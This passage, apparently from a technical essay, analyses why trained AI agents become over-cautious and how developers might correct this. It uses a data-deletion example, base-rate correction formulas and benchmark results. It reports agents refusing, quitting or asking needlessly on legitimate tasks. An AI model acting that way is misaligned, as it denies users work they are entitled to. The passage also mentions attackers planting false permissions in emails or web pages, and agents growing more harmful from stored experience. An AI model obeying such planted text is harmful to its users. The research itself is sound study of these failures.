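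A harsh penalty for harm would have the same effect on the agent's choices as oversampling, so the trained agent's behavior can't show which one was used. Retraining at the deployment rate would show the difference, because an agent with the stated loss of 100 would then delete when it had no evidence, while one with a loss of 11,200, the penalty equivalent to the 10% mix, would still ask.

Limits on how far training can move a model from its starting point can also contribute. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts shared one such limit, and the paper attributes an increase in unnecessary refusals to this sharing. The experiment used prompts, not agent tasks.

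Developers may unintentionally build a grader that favors refusal, either because it gives too much reward for asking or because it is unreliable. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 25% of completed tasks and wrongly passes 25% of uncompleted ones. Completing a task then raises the expected score by only 0.5 instead of 1. If the safety grader makes mistakes only 4% of the time, avoiding harm still raises the expected safety score by 0.92. The agent would learn to value safety almost twice as much as completing the task, although the developer gave them equal weight.

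People who scored *AgentBoundary* runs agreed much less about helpfulness than about risk. So graders used in training may also be less consistent about helpfulness, though nobody has shown this for the agents tested.

### Agents that reuse their own refusals

Some agents keep a memory of past tasks and consult it before starting a new one, so the mix of their experience can change after training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when that memory contains refusals. The model's parameters stayed fixed. The agent stored a short lesson after each task and retrieved the three most relevant lessons at each step.

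When the agents learned only from harmless tasks, they became less careful. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behavior rose from 37% to 51%. To check whether the longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%. Most of the lessons described how to get things done, so they made the agent more likely to act.

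Zhao and colleagues then mixed in experience from 50 harmful tasks. They stored only refusals in one condition, only completed harmful tasks in another, and both in a third. Storing only completed harmful tasks led to a sustained rise in harmful behavior. Adding refusals largely prevented that rise, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, agents with both kinds of experience fell between the other two on safety and completed more harmless tasks than those with refusals alone. The pattern was similar for all four models tested.

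This is evidence that an agent's recent experience affects its caution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the share of dangerous tasks. All three conditions used 50 harmful tasks, so the difference came from how the agent had responded to them. The researchers interpret the drop in completed tasks as over-refusal, but another possible cause is that stored refusals took up some of the three retrieval slots, leaving less room for useful advice. The results are given as curves without exact figures, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

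### What recent system cards report

Companies are starting to report both caution and safety, and the results for agents are mixed. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, but also refuses more legitimate ones. In conversation, Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier, for example by asking what a file is for before making it.

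Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Low rates on such prompts don't show that a model will be equally willing to act when it has tools and a task that sounds dangerous.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add excessive caveats. OpenAI built its main safety tests from difficult cases and warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its agent safety tests measure whether the agent's actions were safe, so an overly cautious agent could do well on them. In its announcement, OpenAI claims that Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. An agent that did this reliably would nearly follow the value-of-information rule.

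OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flag is evidence about the situation, so an agent that sees it can be more careful with a few users without treating everyone as dangerous.

Some refusals come from added safeguards rather than learned caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A security researcher who can't finish a job with Fable 5.1 may be running into those safeguards, which retraining on a different mix of situations wouldn't remove.

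### What over-caution costs users

In 100,000 deletion tasks, an agent that always asks prevents the loss of 100 live data sets and asks 99,900 unnecessary questions, or 999 for each data set it saves. Each unnecessary question lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, so it gives up about 200 to save one data set, twice the penalty for losing it. On average, the agent earns 0.099 less per task than it would by always deleting. If it refused instead of asking, it would earn nothing, and the difference would be 0.899.

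Frequent questions may also make users pay less attention. Suppose that after many pointless questions, a user approves 10% of requests without reading them. When the data is visibly live, the value of asking then falls from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 100, or about −9.3. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users more often let it act without step-by-step approval. Reduced attention could explain this, but growing trust could explain it equally well.

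Excessive caution most affects people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as security testers, fraud investigators and content moderators. These users have a reason to switch to a less cautious model, but they may give up some safety by doing so. The uncensored Qwen completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, but it failed to handle 33.6% of the disguised harmful ones safely, compared with 2.6% for the standard version.

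## Correcting the learned danger rate after training

A developer who finds that a trained agent asks too often may want to fix this without repeating the training. If the agent output the probability that the data is live, the developer could correct it with one multiplication. But agents output actions, so developers have to use rougher methods: more training, a separate estimate of danger, a different prompt, or a second model that edits the agent's reasoning. All of these can also remove caution that the agent needs.

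### The exact correction for a classifier

Medical researchers often recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, so a classifier trained on their data learns that half of all people are ill. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, show how to reuse such a classifier on a population with a different rate of illness. In terms of odds, the correction is

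$$\text{odds}_{\text{dep}}(h)=\text{odds}_{\text{train}}(h)\times\frac{r_{\text{dep}}/(1-r_{\text{dep}})}{r_{\text{train}}/(1-r_{\text{train}})}$$

where r_dep and r_train are the base rates in deployment and training. If the likelihood ratio of the evidence is the same in training and deployment, only the base-rate odds need to change.

In the deletion example, the ratio is (1/999)/(1/9), or 1/111. An estimate of 10% becomes 0.1%, which is below the threshold of 0.198%, so deleting is right. An estimate of 50% becomes 0.9%, so asking is right. Working backward gives the uncorrected estimate above which the agent should ask:

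| Live data in deployment | Multiply the odds by | Ask when the uncorrected estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1/1,111 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 1/111 | 18% |
| 1% | 1/11 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.198% |

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the network classified 90.1% of the cases correctly without the correction and 94.0% with it.

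They also gave a method for when the new base rate is unknown. It starts from the training rate, corrects the classifier's outputs on the new data, takes their average as the new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. In the same test, this raised accuracy to 93.6%, but the estimated rate for the 10% class averaged 14.7%. An estimate that is off by several percentage points would be useless for a danger that occurs in 0.1% of tasks, so a developer would still need to review logs to estimate the rate.

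Neural networks usually compute a raw score, or *logit*, for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 1/111 is the same as lowering the logit for live data by ln 111, about 4.7. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon et al., 2021) uses shifts of this kind, either after training or inside the training loss, to help classifiers recognize rare classes. The deletion agent needs the opposite shift, because its training oversampled the rare class.

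The correction can go wrong if the classifier did not learn the training rate exactly. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proves that the best adjustment divides by the rate implied by the model's own predictions, not by the frequency in the training set. Using that rate raised the accuracy of twelve existing image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. For an agent, the equivalent is the *learned danger rate*, the base rate of danger that its behavior implies. Suppose a model trained on the 10% mix learned a rate of 5%. The right multiplier would be about 1/53, and using 1/111 would make danger look about half as likely as it is.

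The classifier's probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning that events it rates at 10% happen 10% of the time. If it outputs 30% when the true figure on the training mix is 10%, the corrected estimate is 0.38%, and the agent asks when it should delete. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore calibrates a classifier before correcting its base rate. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), this approach beat two methods that retrained the classifier with importance weights, which fits the earlier finding that the effect of weights can fade in large networks. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must already be reasonably accurate, and that later papers rarely mention this assumption.

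Finally, the formula assumes that dangerous cases look the same in training and deployment. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption tends to fail for rare classes, because a few examples don't show how varied the class is. Staged hazards have the same problem, and changing the base rate doesn't fix it.

### Why the correction doesn't work on actions

The probability that an agent asks is different from the probability that the data is live. Suppose an agent trained on the mix asks 99.99% of the time both when it has no evidence and when the files changed last week. Dividing the odds of asking by 111 gives 98.9% in both cases, but at deployment frequencies the agent should delete in the first case and ask in the second.

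The agent's choices don't show how close a decision was, because under the best policy for the mix the agent asks whenever the chance of live data is above 0.198%, whether that chance is 0.2% or 70%.

An agent trained with a penalty for moving away from its original policy may keep a trace. As noted earlier, a penalty of strength β makes its odds of asking e^(Δ/β) times the original odds. Here Δ, the reward advantage of asking, is 101p − 0.2, so a developer who knew β and the original odds could solve for p:

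$$p=\frac{0.2+\beta\,\ln(\text{new odds}/\text{original odds})}{101}$$

If β is 20 and the agent originally asked 5% of the time, it would learn to ask 8% of the time with no evidence and 63% of the time after a recent change to the files. The developer could recover both values of p from these rates and correct them. If β is 1, the agent would ask more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, and small errors in training would hide the difference. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which is unlikely in practice.

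### More training at deployment frequencies

The most direct remedy is to keep training the agent, either on tasks at their deployment frequencies or on the oversampled mix with importance weights, which has the same objective and less noise. SAMPLR applies a similar correction during the original training. Under either form of continued training, asking without evidence earns less reward than deleting, so the agent should eventually stop doing it.

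This correction could be slow, because the gradient given earlier shrinks as π, the probability of asking, approaches 1. At π = 0.5, the uncorrected mix pushed the agent toward asking with a gradient of about 2.5. Once the agent asks 99.9% of the time, deployment frequencies push it back with a gradient of about 0.0001, 25,000 times weaker. A factor of 100 comes from the smaller difference in reward, and a factor of 250 from how rarely the agent still tries deleting. With GRPO, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts would contain any deletion to learn from. A developer may have to make the agent explore more during this phase.

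*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* gives some evidence on how well trained caution survives later training. It used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of responses in which one is better. The agents worked on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where a language model scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Four small open models went through safety training and then helpfulness training, using half the tasks for training and half for testing. The study defines persistence as

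$$\text{Persist}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

"S, H" means safety training followed by helpfulness training, and "S" or "H" alone means the model had only that kind of training. A value of 0 means helpfulness training erased all the safety gains, and 1 means it erased none. On average, 84% of the safety gains survived, with individual models ranging from 64% to about 100%. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived.

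This result seems discouraging for a developer who wants to remove excess caution, but the way the study chose its training pairs may partly explain it. For example, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's drug dose without giving the new amount. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose, which scored 3 for helpfulness. Afterward it asked the user for the amount, which scored 2. The helpfulness training only used pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, so a question that scored 2 could never be the worse response in a pair. The training could discourage outright refusals, which typically score 0, but it could do little to discourage such questions.

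The 84% result therefore shows that caution can survive general helpfulness training, but not that it survives training that specifically rewards acting over asking, as the deletion task would. The result is still useful to a developer who worries that later training will erase justified caution. SCOPE, the computer-use agent, also kept most of its safety through a final stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

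The study covers one training method, one benchmark and four models well behind the current best, and its author hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across all the training configurations (R² = 0.77 for a straight-line fit). Training on both scores at once only moved the models along the same line, although the data included agents that did well on both. More training of this kind might therefore reduce justified caution along with excessive caution.

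A further training phase at deployment frequencies contains almost no visible danger, so the agent could lose the habit of asking when it can see that the data is live. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed share of visibly dangerous tasks in that phase, since their frequency doesn't change the best policy.

### A separate danger estimate

A developer can also train a second model to estimate, from the agent's history, the probability that the data is live. The training environments supply the labels, because their builder knows which data is live. The developer then applies the exact correction to this estimate, and the agent asks only when the corrected probability is above the threshold. Elkan likewise recommended keeping probability estimates separate from costs for classifiers.

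Correcting after training lets the developer change the cutoff without retraining the model. If one customer has live data in 0.1% of deletion tasks and another in 1%, the same model can serve both, with cutoffs of 18% and 2.1%. An 18% cutoff is also much easier to check than a 0.198% one, because it takes far fewer test cases to see whether the estimates are right.

Language models may be usable for estimating danger even when their probabilities are wrong. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru et al., 2025) cites earlier work which found that models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated but still predict whether their answers are correct. If the estimates still rank folders correctly by danger, the developer can pick a cutoff by testing it on labeled cases.

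A guard that only blocks risky actions can't correct over-caution, because an agent that always asks first never proposes a deletion for the guard to approve. *AgentBoundary*, the benchmark with four versions of each task, tested a guard called GuardAgent, which wrote a program to check each agent's tool calls. The guard increased blocking of disguised harmful actions in all four models, but three of them completed fewer of the authorized tasks that looked risky.

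The estimate therefore has to be able to make the agent go ahead. One option is to put it in the agent's history. In training, the agent would see the uncorrected estimate and learn to ask when it is above 0.198%. In deployment, the developer would supply the corrected estimate, which would be 0.1% instead of 10% for a folder with no evidence. This follows from the formula but still needs testing. It would fail if the agent ignored the estimate and judged the folder using the danger rate it learned in training.

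### Changing the prompt

A prompt can change how willing an agent is to act, without any training. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on the ToolEmu tasks with three prompts. They used the standard prompt first. In the second, they told the agent that it could quit at any time. In the third, they told it that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out bad consequences for any action it might take or needed more information to act safely.

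On average, the third prompt raised safety by 0.40 points on the scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The option to quit, without instructions on when to use it, raised safety by only 0.17. The models responded very differently to the third prompt:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
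| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.3% | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The same instruction made one model quit most of its tasks and another quit none, so a developer can't predict how far a prompt will move the threshold. These models are older than the current best ones, which may follow such instructions more consistently.

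The small loss of helpfulness probably understates the loss in ordinary work. ToolEmu's tasks deliberately leave out important details, and the study's simulator made them as hazardous as it could, so quitting was often right. The tests included no harmless tasks, which would have revealed needless quitting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* also notes that ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness largely reward finishing the task safely. If Bonagiri and colleagues used those instructions, an agent that finished less work but caused less harm could keep the same score.

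The quitting study made agents more cautious, but an over-cautious agent needs to become bolder. The earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw and in Codex suggests that this is possible, since OpenClaw's instructions to keep using tools were associated with more completed tasks. However, a general instruction to be bolder would also apply in situations where the danger is visible.

A more precise prompt would state the base rate, for example that about one folder in 1,000 on this system is still in use. An agent that followed Bayes' rule would then delete a folder if it saw no sign of use, but still ask first if the files had changed recently. Language models often fail to follow Bayes' rule even when the prompt gives the starting probabilities, so this may not work without training. A developer could train the agent to do this by giving groups of tasks different danger rates and stating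 the true rate in each prompt. Because the rate would be part of the history, the agent could learn a different threshold for each rate.

Stating what the agent is allowed to do can turn ambiguous danger into visible danger. If the operator's prompt says that the agent may delete anything in a certain folder, the base rate no longer matters for deletions there. But agents don't always act on such statements. The risky-looking tasks in *AgentBoundary* include facts that make them permissible, such as the use of a sandbox, and GPT-5.5 still failed most of them. An attacker can also write a false permission into an email or a web page, so the agent has to know which sources can grant permission.

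### Editing the agent's reasoning before each action

*AgentBoundary* tests a module that corrects the agent's reasoning during the task. Many agents write a short thought before each action. The module, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, reads the user's instruction, the names of the tools, the earlier thoughts and tool outputs, and the current thought. It returns an edited thought, and the unchanged agent uses it to choose an action.

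The module learned from its training data to leave safe and useful thoughts unchanged, to redirect thoughts that would lead to harm, and to change needless refusals so that the work continues. The training and test tasks came from different families.

Across ten configurations, agents with the module completed on average 18.2 percentage points more of the authorized tasks that looked risky and handled 5.4 points more of the disguised harmful tasks safely. Completion rose in all ten, and safety on the disguised tasks held steady or improved in eight. DeepSeek V4 Flash had got both versions of the earlier school bulletin example wrong. With the module, it published the notice praising the student and refused to produce the one mocking her.

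Four models also ran with GuardAgent and with an untrained version of the editor. Each cell gives the share of risky-looking authorized tasks completed, then the share of disguised harmful tasks handled safely:

| Model | Agent alone | GuardAgent | Untrained editor | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 18.2% / 99.9% | 46.7% / 87.6% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 36.4% / 98.9% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
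| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 26.0% / 94.6% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 38.5% / 83.5% | 26.8% / 91.9% | 41.9% / 83.9% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

The untrained editor accounted for 18 points of GPT-5.5's 29-point gain in completion, but it also lowered safety on the disguised tasks by 12 points, which suggests that it removed justified caution. Training the editor on both kinds of mistake restored the lost safety and raised completion further.

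Even the trained editor lowered GPT-5.5's safety score over all four versions of the tasks, from 99.4% to 95.5%. The score on the disguised harmful version stayed at 99.5%, so the scores on the other three must have fallen by about 16 points combined. Some of that drop could come from lawful tasks, where an agent that used to refuse now makes tool calls that the judge considers risky. Some could come from openly harmful tasks, which would be more worrying.

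The module does not correct the base rate of danger. It seems to work mainly by getting the agent to judge an action by its effects instead of by alarming words. Each family of tasks in the module's training data has two harmful versions and two lawful ones, so harmful tasks probably made up about half of the data unless later filtering changed the balance. In cases that remain ambiguous, the module could therefore greatly overestimate how common danger is in deployment. The training and test tasks came from the same kind of generator, so the gains may be smaller on real work. The module also adds a model call before most actions.

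### Keeping justified caution

The exact correction preserves well-founded caution. An estimate of 99.9% on the training mix becomes 90%, which is still far above the threshold, and an estimate of 100% doesn't change. The corrected agent chooses differently from the one trained on the mix only when the evidence multiplies the odds that the data is live by between 0.018 and 1.98. More training, new prompts and edited reasoning can change the agent's choices whatever the evidence.

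Average reward won't reveal this damage, because a correction that made the agent completely reckless would look like an improvement. An agent that deletes everything, including data it can see is live, earns 0.899 per task in deployment, while one that always asks earns 0.8.

A developer should instead test the agent before and after the correction on folders with different amounts of evidence of danger, and compare the results separately for each group. After a successful correction, the agent deletes when it has no such evidence, still asks when files changed last week, and always asks when a running service reads the data. If it still asks without evidence, the correction was too weak. If it stops asking in either of the other two cases, the correction has removed caution the agent needed. These tests need far more live data than real use would supply, so the developer has to oversample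 danger again, this time to measure the agent.
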